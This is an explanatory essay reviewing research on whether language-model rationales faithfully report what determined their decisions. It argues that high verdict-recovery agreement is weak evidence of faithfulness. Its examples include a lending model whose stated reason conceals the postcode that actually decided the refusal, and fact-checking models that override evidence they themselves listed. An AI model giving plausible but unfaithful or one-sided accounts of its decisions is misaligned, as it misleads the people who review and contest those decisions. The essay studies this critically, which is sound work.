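# Why high cold-reconstruction agreement is weak evidence that a rationale is faithful

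## What a cold-reconstruction study measures, and three claims drawn from it

Large language models make or recommend decisions in areas such as lending, grading and content moderation, and they can write out reasons for each decision. Nothing guarantees that these reasons describe what led to the decision. One test, cold reconstruction, gives the written reasons to a reader who has not seen the decision and asks them to work out what the model decided. A high success rate is weak evidence that the reasons are faithful, meaning that they report what determined the decision, though it is often treated as proof. It can be good evidence for other things.

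### The procedure and its three arms

A study of this kind runs as follows.

1. The *producing model* receives a *case*, the material it has to decide on, such as a loan application. It returns a verdict and a *rationale*, the text it gives as its reasons. The rationale may come before the verdict or after it.
2. The experimenter withholds the verdict and keeps the rationale.
3. A fresh reader, the *reconstruction judge*, receives the rationale, with or without the case, and names the verdict it thinks the producing model reached. The judge may be a person or another model. It has no access to the verdict or to the producing model's internal state.
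4. The experimenter counts the matches. *Agreement* is the share of cases in which the judge's answer equals the producing model's verdict.

A match means that the judge named the producing model's decision, even if it was wrong. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) scored matches with the model's chosen move separately from matches with the correct move. GPT-4.1-mini chose and explained moves in 200 chess endgame puzzles. Parfenova deleted explicit mentions of the move from each explanation and gave the board and the remaining text to a reader model. When GPT-4.1-mini was also the reader, it recovered the move it had chosen in 38 to 40 per cent of puzzles, depending on the style of explanation, and the correct move in only 6 to 9 per cent.

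The same experiment suggests that the choice of judge matters. With Llama-3.3-70B or Qwen3-32B as the judge, recovery of the chosen move fell to between 6 and 10 per cent. A judge that shares the producing model's habits can reach the same answer without much help from the text. If the judge and the producing model are the same deterministic system, the case alone is enough to produce perfect agreement.

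For this reason a single match rate is hard to interpret, and a full study has three arms:

| Arm | What the judge sees | What the judge can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale only | The written reasons | The text, and general knowledge of how such decisions tend to go |
| Case only | The material the producing model decided on | The facts of the case, and the judge's own view of the right verdict |
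| Case plus rationale | Both | All of the above |

Agreement in the case-only arm is the *case-only baseline*. Subtracting it from agreement with case and rationale gives the *gain*. Write x for the case, r for the rationale, v for the producing model's verdict and J for the judge's answer. Then

gain = share of cases with J(x, r) = v − share of cases with J(x) = v.

Suppose a judge matches 92 out of 100 verdicts when it has both the case and the rationale, and 88 when it has only the case. The headline figure is 92 per cent agreement, but adding the rationale raises agreement by 4 percentage points.

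Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, built all three arms into one measure. They trained a language model, the judge, to predict another model's outputs. During training they randomly dropped either the case or the explanation, so that the same judge could later answer from either text alone or from both.

Parfenova also ran the three arms on 50 of the puzzles. Llama-3.3-70B recovered the chosen move in 4.7 per cent of trials from the board alone, in none from the explanation alone, and in 7.3 per cent from the board with the masked explanation. The gain of 2.6 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The figures are low partly because the model returned a usable move in about half the trials or fewer, and the rest counted as failures. The zero from the explanation alone is still informative, because a remark about king activity or a passed pawn identifies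 a move only for someone who can see the board. A reader may therefore need the case to make use of a rationale.

### Three claims

People who cite high agreement may have any of these claims in mind:

- *Reader sufficiency*: a given reader can reach the verdict from the rationale.
- *Information beyond the judge's priors*: the rationale brings the judge closer to the verdict than the case and the judge's background knowledge already had. The gain measures this.
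- *Faithfulness*: the rationale reports the factors that in fact determined the producing model's verdict.

An invented example shows how they can differ. A lender uses a language model to decide on loan applications. One applicant has a steady income, no missed payments, a credit history of fourteen months and an address in a certain postcode. The model refuses the loan, and its rationale cites the short credit history but not the postcode. In fact, the postcode decided the outcome. The model would have approved the loan if the applicant had lived elsewhere and everything else had been the same. It would still have refused if the applicant had had the same address and a ten-year credit history.

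For this applicant, the judge in the application-only arm sees a fairly sound borrower and wrongly answers "approved". In the rationale-only arm, the judge answers "refused". The judge who sees both texts also answers "refused", because the rationale settles how to weigh the fourteen months. The rationale is therefore sufficient for the judge to recover the decision, and it adds information the judge lacked, but it is a false account of how the decision was made.

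A rationale can be sufficient and still add nothing. Suppose another applicant at the same lender has no income, went bankrupt last month, and asks for a large sum. The rationale cites the bankruptcy and the missing income. The judge answers "refused" in every arm, so agreement is perfect and the gain is zero. The rationale may still be unfaithful, because the model may have refused because of the postcode again rather than the bankruptcy.

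A rationale can also be faithful when reconstruction fails. If the model had written only that the postcode mattered most in its decision about the first applicant, its rationale would have been true. But a reader who did not know how the model treats that postcode could not have worked out from the rationale whether the loan was approved.

Reader sufficiency and added information both relate a text to a reader, so the result can change with the reader. Faithfulness relates the text to the model that produced it. In *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, Wang (2026) draws similar distinctions about the use of language models to account for human choices. Wang separates predicting what a person will choose, writing a plausible rationale for the choice, and explaining it, and argues that each needs its own evidence. A system may predict choices well and describe them in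 persuasive psychological language, but those successes would look the same whether or not it had found the cause. The parallel is not exact, because the causes in Wang's problem lie in a person and not in the model that writes the account. Wang's proposal to credit the strongest claim that the evidence supports still applies.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

The usual reference for the distinction between plausible and faithful explanations is *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Either can occur without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations and then produces one for each of a model's decisions. Its explanations will tend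 to sound right, but nothing makes them reflect how the model reached those decisions. They also describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case.

Cold reconstruction measures whether a rationale is sufficient for readers to recover the verdict, which is not quite the same as whether they find it plausible. Every reader would recover the verdict from "refused because the surname begins with K", but nobody would find that rationale persuasive. The lending rationale is more dangerous because it is both plausible and sufficient.

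Jacovi and Goldberg give a reason to doubt that a reader's success is even indirect evidence of faithfulness. They argue against a closely related idea, rating explanations by how well people perform with their help. They imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting words in the input. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users come to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached any answer. Jacovi and Goldberg admit the example is extreme, but it shows that a reader can benefit from any correlation between the explanation and the outcome, even one that doesn't depend on the system's reasons.

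On the other side, a true account of a decision ought to let a reader work the decision out, so a rationale from which nobody can recover the verdict looks suspect. Chan, Nie and colleagues (2022) suggest in *FRAME* that consistency between rationale and verdict can be a prerequisite for faithfulness, though it cannot fully capture faithfulness. The true but unhelpful remark about the postcode shows that even this prerequisite holds only loosely. Arguing from a recovered verdict to a true account takes a much stronger premise. Jacovi and Goldberg identify one such premise behind existing tests, the model assumption, which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. The reconstruction judge and the lender's model both arrive at "refused", but the judge gets there from the credit history and the lender's model from the postcode. One shared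 verdict does not refute an assumption about whole patterns of prediction, but cold reconstruction uses only one verdict per rationale.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, and Jacovi and Goldberg expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable, so they ask for graded criteria. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a demanding standard, under which a faithful explanation describes a correct causal abstraction of the model's computation, meaning a simplified account whose causes correspond to causes in the model. The paper also allows that an incomplete account can be informative. A lending rationale could omit a slight effect of income and still be faithful enough for most purposes, but it would have to name the postcode.

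### Faithfulness and causal reliance on the text

Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of step-by-step reasoning, before they answer. If the written text helped to produce the verdict, there was *causal reliance on the text*. This differs from faithfulness, and in the lending example either could occur without the other.

A model might refuse an application first and then write, truthfully, that the postcode decided the matter. This report is faithful, but the verdict did not rely on it because the verdict came first. If the model instead writes its reasons first, the postcode might lead it to write that the credit history is too short, and that sentence might lead it to refuse. If someone had replaced the sentence with a favourable one, the model would have approved the application. In this case the verdict did rely on the text, even though the text omits the postcode,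 which led the model to write it.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, give these relations a formal shape. They write P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, and define three properties:

- *Sufficiency*: the uncertainty about the answer given the chain of thought, H(A | C), is low. They measure it with an outside model as the reader, which brings it close to reader sufficiency.
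- *Completeness*: once the chain of thought is known, the prompt carries almost no further information about the answer, I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. The lending rationale fails here, because among applicants with the same rationale the postcode would still help to predict the verdict.
- *Necessity*: the answer depends causally on the chain of thought. This is reliance on the text.

The three claims are logically independent. A chain of thought can contain enough to determine the answer even if the model answered straight from the prompt, and a text that the answer depends on can still leave out something in the prompt that mattered. Reading transcripts is not enough to establish necessity, because testing it requires altering the text and checking whether the answer changes. Cold reconstruction only gives the unaltered text to someone else.

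They call a chain of thought faithful only if it has all three properties, so their definition of faithfulness includes reliance, while the one used here does not. Researchers have not settled whether it should. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) describes one line of work in which a chain of thought counts as faithful if changing it changes the answer, and another in which researchers plant a misleading cue in the prompt and check whether the text acknowledges using it. The paper also notes an argument that text can be faithful without directly causing the answer.

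*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) draws a related distinction between two definitions of faithfulness, using short synthetic chains in which an expression leads to an intermediate step and then to a solution. Under the consistency-based definition, a chain is faithful if each step matches the correct one. The test for the stronger definition replaces the intermediate step with one that conflicts with the original expression, then checks whether the solution follows the expression or the new step. According to the paper, consistency alone cannot distinguish real step-by-step reasoning from an explanation after the fact. The same limit applies to agreement between a rationale and a verdict.

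### The names this test goes by

"Cold reconstruction" is not an established term. In published work, researchers have used the test or close variants of it under several other names, and the differences between these versions affect what a score means.

- *Simulatability* and *forward simulation*. Jacovi and Goldberg credit forward simulation to Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), who proposed asking people to predict a model's decision from the input and the explanation alone. Hase and colleagues add a control for explanations that give the output away.
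- *Rationale-label consistency*. Chan and colleagues use this for the match between a rationale and the model's predicted label. They compute it as a gain, with the case-only score subtracted.
- *Explanation accuracy*. According to Hase and colleagues, Kumar and Talukdar (2020) gave this name to a test in which people recover labels from explanations alone. The target there was the correct label and not the model's own verdict, so a high score answers a different question.
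- *Verdict recovery* and *self-consistency*. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, study language models that compare pairs of answers, and they measure how often the preference implied by a rationale matches the model's own verdict; human readers, too, can usually recover that verdict from the rationale alone. "Self-consistency" has an unrelated and older use, for sampling several chains of thought and taking the most common answer.
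- *Move recoverability*. This is Parfenova's term in the chess study, with the caution that it is a behavioural proxy for faithfulness and gives no direct evidence about the model's internal computation.
- *Predicting the final verdict from the rationale*. *READER* (2026), which presents a detector of machine-written text, trains a simple classifier to guess the detector's verdict from its rationale, and repeats the test with the label words removed. The paper describes the result as a measure of predictiveness and of alignment with the verdict.

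A related but harder test is often also called "simulatability". In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tell the reader what the model decided on the original case, then ask the reader to predict its decision on a similar case with some details changed, once with the explanation and once without. They call the difference in accuracy the *simulatability gain*. Because the reader already knows the original verdict, an explanation that merely restates it gives no advantage.

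## Sufficiency: when a reader can reach the verdict from the rationale

Cold reconstruction tests reader sufficiency directly. If a reader given only the rationale names the producing model's verdict in 90 of 100 cases, the rationales were enough for that reader about 90 per cent of the time. This inference requires no assumption about how the model works.

Agreement can be high simply because one verdict is common. If a lender's model refuses 85 of every 100 applications, a reader who always answers "refused" will match the model's verdict 85 per cent of the time without reading any rationales. Reporting agreement separately for refusals and approvals exposes this, as does letting readers answer "can't tell" instead of making them guess.

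### When the reader is the model itself

"Sufficiency" has another meaning in research on explanations, and the two are easy to confuse. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, set out a benchmark of seven datasets in which a rationale is a set of snippets from the input, such as the phrases in a film review that mark it as favourable. Because the snippets are part of the input, an experimenter can show the model the snippets alone, or everything except the snippets. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that the model gives to its chosen class j when it sees the full input x, r for the snippets, and x \ r for the input with the snippets deleted. The two measures are

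sufficiency = m(x)ⱼ − m(r)ⱼ

comprehensiveness = m(x)ⱼ − m(x \ r)ⱼ

A good rationale has a low sufficiency score, because the model stays almost as confident when it sees only the snippets, and a high comprehensiveness score, because the model loses confidence without them. Suppose a model gives "favourable" a probability of 0.95 on the whole review, 0.90 on the snippets alone and 0.60 on the review with the snippets removed. Sufficiency is then 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05, and comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.60 = 0.35.

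In cold reconstruction, someone other than the model reads the rationale, and only their verdict is scored, not their confidence. Comprehensiveness has no counterpart there, because a free-text rationale is not part of the loan application and deleting it leaves the application unchanged. DeYoung and colleagues designed sufficiency and comprehensiveness to assess faithfulness. Both are better suited to this than a stranger's success at reaching the verdict, because they change what the model sees and record how it responds. Still, DeYoung and colleagues call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

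A recent study of human rights cases shows how far apart the two kinds of sufficiency can be. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal experts disagree with rationale extraction techniques for explaining ECtHR case outcome*, trained a classifier to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. They then used automatic methods to extract the snippets behind each prediction, and scored the snippets with normalised versions of the two measures. Write ŷ for the predicted class, R for the snippets and 0 for an input with all its text masked. The sufficiency part is

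Suff(R) = 1 − max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | R))

NormSuff(R) = (Suff(R) − Suff(0)) / (1 − Suff(0))

and the comprehensiveness part is

Comp(R) = max(0, p(ŷ | x) − p(ŷ | x \ R))

NormComp(R) = Comp(R) / (1 − Suff(0))

Higher is better on both of these scales. A normalised sufficiency of 0 means that the classifier was no more confident with the snippets than with a blank page, and 1 means that the snippets preserved all its confidence. If the film classifier gives "favourable" a probability of 0.50 on a blank page, its normalised scores are 0.89 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness.

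The best extraction method, MaRC, scored 0.61 for sufficiency and 0.78 for comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen snippets. Another method, ISR, scored 0.28 and 0.62. Namazov and colleagues then gave a legal expert the snippets from ten cases in which the court had found a violation, without the rest of each case. They asked whether the snippets supported that finding and whether they were enough to deduce it. The expert answered no to both questions for the MaRC snippets in seven cases and for the ISR snippets in nine.

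Many of the snippets were bare dates, nouns without verbs, or fragments such as "stated that, based". The expert found passages that another lawyer had picked by hand from the same cases far more sufficient, although they had fewer words in total than the MaRC snippets. The sample was small, with ten cases and one assessor, and the expert rated the snippets without having to guess a hidden verdict. Still, the classifier evidently kept much of its confidence on text that was useless to a lawyer.

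### Recovering verdicts without the question or the answers

The closest published match to a cold reconstruction with human readers is the experiment by Mikhailov and colleagues. For each pair of answers to an instruction, twelve producing models each wrote a rationale and then chose answer A, answer B or a tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. Human annotators had already judged the same 2,205 pairs in seven languages, so each verdict could be compared with a human label.

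The readers were members of the research team, two for each of English, Norwegian and Urdu. They saw the rationale but not the instruction or the answers, and chose between A, B, a tie and "can't tell". Of the 465 rationales in the sample, the models wrote 390 and the human annotators wrote the other 75, which served as a control. Both readers in each language labelled 45 of the model-written rationales and agreed on 92 per cent of them, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect).

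The readers recovered the writer's preference from 99 per cent of the human-written controls. When the model's verdict disagreed with the human label, the readers recovered the model's verdict from 87 per cent of the 194 rationales and the human annotators' preferred verdict from 2 per cent. For most of the rest, they answered "can't tell". Recovery of the model's verdict was highest in English, at 92 per cent, and lowest in Urdu, at 83 per cent.

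The 2 per cent is less striking given that it could not have exceeded 13 per cent, since a reader who recovered the model's verdict cannot also have recovered a different one. A better comparison is between the verdicts that the human annotators shared and those they rejected. The readers recovered 85 per cent of the first group and about the same share of the second. The models' rationales conveyed wrong verdicts as clearly as right ones, so a high recovery rate is not evidence that the verdicts are correct. "Wrong" here means only that the verdict differed from one annotator's choice, which somebody else had reviewed.

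Mikhailov and colleagues also used an automatic reader, which let them cover far more rationales. The reader was an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. For each rationale, it scored three statements: that A is better, that B is better, and that the two are equally good. The highest-scoring statement counted as the recovered verdict. The table gives the results for verdicts that disagreed with the human label.

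| Reader | Rationales | Model's verdict recovered | Human-preferred verdict recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 194 in three languages | 87% | 2% |
| Entailment model | The same 194 | 70% | 14% |
| Entailment model | Full set, six languages | 65.8% | 17.8% |
| Entailment model | Those with text left after masking, before masking | 64.4% | 18.7% |
| Entailment model | The same, after masking | 59.0% | 22.5% |

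The last three rows give equal weight to A, B and tie verdicts, so they are not strictly comparable with the first two. But on the same 194 rationales, the program missed many verdicts that people found. Its rate of agreement with the human readers also varied by the model that wrote the rationales, from 54 per cent for Qwen3-32B to 95 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, with only 24 to 39 rationales per model. Ranking models by agreement could therefore partly reflect how well the program reads each model's prose.

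The masking test addresses label leakage. Many of the rationales state the preferred answer outright, and a reader can copy it without following any reasons. Deleting only the explicit verdict labels made almost no difference. A harsher mask deleted every sentence that contained a word of preference or equality, such as "better" or "tie". The program still recovered the model's verdict from 59.0 per cent of the rationales for wrong verdicts, and the human-preferred verdict from 22.5 per cent. So something besides the announcement pointed to the verdict. It is hard to say how much, because the mask misses some statements of preference, such as "Response B is more natural", and removes some real reasons, such as "better sentence structure". Nobody repeated the masked test with human readers.

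None of this tests what caused the verdicts. In a separate experiment, Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers, and on average the models kept the same verdict in only 64.8 per cent of comparisons. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, chose the first answer in both orders 45.7 per cent of the time. The models wrote no rationales in that experiment, so we can't tell from it whether they would have mentioned the order. But if a model chooses B because B came first, and then writes a paragraph on B's merits, a reader will infer the verdict from the paragraph just as easily as if the model had chosen B for those merits.

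### Verdicts that go against the listed evidence

The rationales in that experiment mostly supported their verdicts. A model can also write down the evidence against its verdict and still give that verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (Xu, 2026) documents this in models that check claims against a set of evidence. The models could answer that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, conflicts, or is insufficient. Xu took claims labeled as conflicting in the AVeriTeC dataset and counted how often a model answered "supports" or "refutes" instead.

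One of these claims is that face masks cause hypoxia. The evidence generally refutes this for healthy people but adds a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered "refutes" with an average confidence of 0.96. Four newer models, each tested separately on 150 such claims, picked a side on between 21 and 48 per cent of them. They did so even though the prompt included a detailed definition of "conflicting", three worked examples of it and an instruction not to reduce a mixed case to one direction.

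Xu then split the task into two steps. The model first listed the evidence for and against the claim. Then, in a fresh context, it received the claim, the evidence and its own list, and gave a verdict. Some verdicts still took a side on claims labelled as conflicting, and for these Xu checked whether the list included evidence for the other side.

| Model | Verdicts that took a side | Of these, own list included opposing evidence |
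|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 27 | 18 (67%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 33 | 23 (70%) |
| gpt-oss-120b | 58 | 27 (47%) |
| Mistral Small 4 | 37 | 13 (35%) |

When a model overrode its own list, the median number of opposing items was two. Writing the list helped a little. Three of the four models then took sides less often, but GPT-5.6 Terra also called one-sided evidence conflicting more often, with the rate rising from 9 to 20 per cent.

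Xu also went back to the original, single-step verdicts and asked each model, in a fresh context, whether the evidence contained both material support and material refutation. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had taken a side, and Claude Sonnet 5 for 28 of 45. The other two models failed Xu's validity checks for this question. As Xu points out, a model that recognises a conflict when asked may not have used that recognition when it gave its verdict.

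Xu did not run a cold reconstruction, but the study suggests how one would turn out. A reader given only the list, which has entries on both sides, would have good reason to answer "conflicting" and would miss the verdict. In the ordinary single-step format, the model writes out its reasoning before its verdict. Xu measured the probabilities in 279 such responses from gpt-oss-120b and found that, after the reasoning, the model gave the verdict word a probability of at least 99.99 per cent every time. Xu's explanation is that the model commits to a verdict in the reasoning and then only restates it. A reader given that reasoning would probably recover nearly every verdict.

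Agreement can therefore depend on which part of a model's output the experimenter counts as the rationale. It can also be higher for less candid rationales, because the verdict is easier to infer when a rationale mentions only the winning side than when it sets out both. Anyone who selects models or prompts for high agreement thus risks selecting for the omission of contrary evidence.

The study's labels are a weak point. Two reviewers independently re-examined 20 of the claims. One thought three should keep the "conflicting" label and the other thought two should, but none of the claims they picked were the same. Some of the verdicts Xu counts as errors may be defensible judgements that one piece of evidence outweighs another. If so, the fault is in the list, which leaves out the weighing.

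### What low agreement can mean

A reader may fail to recover a verdict for different reasons, and the pattern of wrong answers helps to distinguish them. Suppose the lender's model refuses an application, and its rationale lists the applicant's steady income, lack of missed payments and fourteen months of credit history, but not how the model weighed these facts. Readers will answer "can't tell" or fall back on their own view of a good borrower.

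If the model instead writes that "the length of the credit history was decisive", readers will give different answers, because some will consider fourteen months long enough and others too short.

If the model writes only about the applicant's strengths and then refuses the application, the readers will agree with one another but not with the model. This pattern deserves the closest attention because the stated reasons support a different verdict from the one the model gave.

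Low agreement can also result from errors by the reader. The entailment model that Mikhailov and colleagues used recovered the writer's preference from between 81 and 88 per cent of human-written rationales in six languages, but from only 56 per cent in Yoruba. Thirteen of the Yoruba rationales stated that "Response B is the best in every respect", and the model classified all thirteen as preferring A. Without human-written rationales to check against, the low Yoruba scores would have looked like a defect in the models that generated the rationales. Mikhailov and colleagues left Yoruba out of the automatic results. Any study that reports low agreement needs a similar control set of rationales whose verdicts a competent reader ought to recover.

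The human readers answered "can't tell" for 7.7 per cent of the model-written rationales. In their notes on these, they cited ungrammatical Norwegian and Urdu more than bad reasoning. They flagged a contradiction between the reasoning and its stated conclusion in only 1.8 per cent. A very different mixture of faults could have produced the same overall agreement rate, so the breakdown is worth publishing along with that rate.

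A terse rationale can be faithful even if some readers can't work out the verdict from it. Suppose a bank's model outputs only "Decided on 7(b)" as its rationale for a loan decision. If clause 7(b) of the lending manual requires two years of credit history, and the model did apply it, the rationale is faithful. An underwriter who knows the manual, and knows that the bank cites this clause only when an applicant fails to meet it, can tell that the loan was refused. An applicant who doesn't know what 7(b) is can only guess. Agreement would be near perfect among such underwriters and near chance among such applicants.

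An automatic reader can miss the verdict in a short rationale even when the meaning is plain. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro had preferred answer B. The mask removed the opening sentence, which stated this preference, and left the criticism that answer A confuses general benefits with unique selling points and is therefore less precise. Most people would infer that the writer preferred B. The entailment model gave all three verdicts very low scores, with A's slightly the highest.

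Asking for longer rationales would not obviously help. When the models judged one criterion at a time, their rationales averaged 65 words, compared with 33 when they judged all five together. The entailment model recovered the verdict about equally often from the longer and shorter rationales.

### What a sufficient rationale is good for

Sufficiency is valuable in itself wherever somebody must check or contest a decision. Namazov and colleagues make this point about law, where decisions depend heavily on proper justification. Someone reviewing a refused loan needs to know the stated reason before they can check whether it is true and whether the lender's policy permits a refusal for that reason. A rationale such as "Fourteen months of credit history, against a minimum of two years" makes both checks possible. An applicant who has ten years of history can then appeal by disputing the fourteen-month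 figure.

The reviewer can do all this without knowing what went on inside the model, because they are judging whether the stated reasons justify the outcome. But an appeal can still leave the applicant no better off if the stated reason was not the real one. In the postcode example, correcting the credit history would only lead to another refusal, presumably for a new stated reason. The reviewer could overturn the decision on its stated ground and never learn that the postcode was involved.

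Failed reconstructions can also help an organisation choose which decisions to review. An organisation that handles thousands of decisions could give every rationale to a fresh reader and send the mismatches to a person. This would catch verdicts that the stated reasons don't support and rationales too vague for the people affected to answer. It would miss wrong or biased decisions with well-argued rationales, so the organisation would still need to check a sample of the matches.

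For any of these uses, the reconstruction judge should resemble the people who will read the rationales. A language model is cheaper than a lawyer or a panel of loan applicants, but Namazov and colleagues found it a poor substitute. They had three open-weight models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, assess 30 sets of extracts that their legal expert had also assessed. The best kappa with the expert on whether the extracts were sufficient was 0.29, with a confidence interval that reached down to zero. Larger models may do better, but a lender that wants to know whether applicants can follow its refusals will learn most by asking applicants.

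## Information beyond what the judge already knew

A judge may reach the model's verdict without relying on the rationale. Suppose the lender's model decides 1,000 loan applications and refuses 700 of them. A judge that sees each application with its rationale matches the model's verdict 940 times. Many of those matches would have happened without the rationales. The judge may have guessed the most common verdict, decided the case from the facts in the application, or filled gaps in the rationale with knowledge it shares with the model. Each of these possibilities needs its own control.

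### Guessing the commonest verdict

A judge who always answers "refused" matches 70 per cent of the verdicts. This majority-verdict baseline should be reported alongside every agreement rate. A judge who sees only the applications matches 88 per cent. Adding the rationales raises agreement to 94 per cent, a gain of 6 percentage points, or 60 applications.

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as a correction for chance:

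κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the producing model each kept their own frequencies of "refused" and "approved" but their answers were otherwise unrelated. If the judge also refuses 700 applications, pₑ = 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, and κ = (0.94 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.86. For the judge who always answers "refused", the most common verdict, pₑ = 1 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.3 = 0.70, which equals the observed agreement, so kappa is zero.

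| What the judge does | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "refused" | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Reads the application only, refuses 700 | 88% | 58% | 0.71 |
| Reads the application and the rationale, refuses 700 | 94% | 58% | 0.86 |

The judge in the middle row has never seen a rationale and still scores 0.71, because both it and the lender's model can tell good borrowers from bad ones. Kappa doesn't correct for this, since its chance-agreement term, pₑ, depends only on how often each party gives each verdict. If two parties tend to refuse the same applications, that counts as agreement beyond chance, whatever the reason.

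*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber et al., 2025) lists Cohen's kappa among the similarity measures that do not adjust for accuracy. Two models that are each right on 90 per cent of cases, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of two-way decisions. If each verdict is correct in half the cases, and each model errs equally often in both directions, the agreement expected by chance (pₑ) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64, although neither model has learned anything from the other. Error consistency, an older measure that Goel and colleagues build on, uses the 82 per cent as the chance level and gives (0.82 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.

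Error consistency requires a known right answer for every case, which a lender may not have. The case-only arm works without those answers because it measures how often the judge reaches the model's verdict without seeing the rationale.

Kappa can also be very low despite high agreement when nearly all the verdicts are the same. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people checked whether particular steps occurred in models' reasoning about European Court of Human Rights cases. They agreed 97 per cent of the time, yet kappa was 0.14, which the paper attributes to the lopsided labels. A lender that refuses almost everyone would have the same problem, so it is safest to publish the verdict frequencies and raw agreement along with kappa.

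### Deciding the case afresh

Rationales usually repeat facts from the case. If one begins "The applicant owes £31,000 on credit cards and missed four payments last year", a judge can stop reading there and use its own judgment to refuse the loan. The rationale-only arm then partly tests what the judge would decide from a shorter version of the case, as a case-only arm would.

The control is a neutral summary of the facts the rationale mentions. The experimenter copies those facts from the application form, in the form's order, and leaves out the verdict, any weighing of the facts, and loaded words such as "only" or "poor". A fresh judge then decides from the summary alone. If agreement is 91 per cent with the rationales and 87 per cent with the summaries, the rationales' wording and reasoning add 4 percentage points to the agreement a judge can reach from the facts alone.

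The choice of facts is itself a clue to the decision. A rationale that lists four weaknesses and no strengths points to a refusal, and so will a summary of the same facts. A second summary, covering the whole application, shows how much of the agreement comes from this selection. If it produces 84 per cent agreement, the selection accounts for 3 points. Whether to credit the rationale with those 3 points depends on the purpose of the study, and the experimenter should decide before seeing the results.

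*REV* (2022) proposes a related comparison. It measures the new information in a rationale against a "vacuous" one that merely joins the input and the label in a statement, for example "This applicant with fourteen months of credit history is refused". Since that baseline already contains the verdict, a rationale earns nothing by stating it. Both *REV* and the later *RORA* (2024) use a quantity called conditional V-information. With R for the rationale, B for the baseline text and Y for the label, it is

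I(R → Y | B) = H(Y | B) − H(Y | B, R)

where H is the lowest average surprise about the label that any predictor in a chosen set V can achieve. The amount of information therefore depends on which readers V contains. Unlike agreement, the measure also picks up changes in confidence. If a rationale raises a judge's probability for the true verdict from 0.60 to 0.90, the judge matches in both arms and the gain is zero, but the rationale has supplied log₂(0.90 / 0.60) ≈ 0.58 bits.

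*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that automatic judges decide cases afresh. The researchers asked language models to predict the outputs of text classifiers, such as one that infers people's occupations from their biographies. In the barest condition, the judge saw only the text and the names of the possible classes, with no explanations, examples or classifier outputs. It still matched the classifier more than 70 per cent of the time on several datasets. The researchers had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a judge that always gave the correct label would have scored only 50 per cent.

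Explanations made little difference to these scores. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the class "dentist" with the words "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "Scholarship", "Ph.D." and "Professor" as a concept that counted against that class. The judge averaged 71.2 per cent with either. On film reviews, judges gave the correct label almost every time, whatever else the prompt contained. Explicitly telling judges to simulate the classifier generally lowered their agreement with it.

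These explanations had less chance to help than a rationale has in a cold reconstruction, because they accompanied worked examples, not the text the judge had to classify. The judges were also fairly small models, with at most 15 billion parameters, and answered without a reasoning phase. Three of the four did slightly better with explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B did worse. The high baseline is still relevant to cold reconstruction, since it shows that a judge can predict another model well from the case alone.

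### Filling gaps from shared knowledge

A judge in that experiment had to reproduce at least 40 per cent of the classifier's mistakes to reach 70 per cent agreement, even if it matched all of the classifier's correct answers. Skill at the task can't explain these shared mistakes, so either the judge and the classifier were misled by the same texts, or some of the "correct" labels were wrong.

Shared knowledge matters most when a rationale leaves something out. If the lender's model writes only "fourteen months of credit history", a judge trained on similar text may fill in the missing rule that lenders often want two years, and so answer "refused". Agreement then overstates how much the text conveys to an applicant who doesn't know the rule.

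Language models tend to overlook gaps of this kind. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, took 450 mathematical solutions in which human annotators had approved every step. They deleted 10 to 70 per cent of the steps from the middle of each solution and asked three models to rate how complete the remaining reasoning was, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 produced the reference scores on the same scale, with access to the full solution and the deleted steps.

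| Middle steps deleted | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | o4-mini | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.82 | 3.90 | 3.75 | 3.47 |
| 30% | 3.74 | 3.86 | 3.63 | 3.06 |
| 50% | 3.39 | 3.67 | 3.26 | 2.44 |
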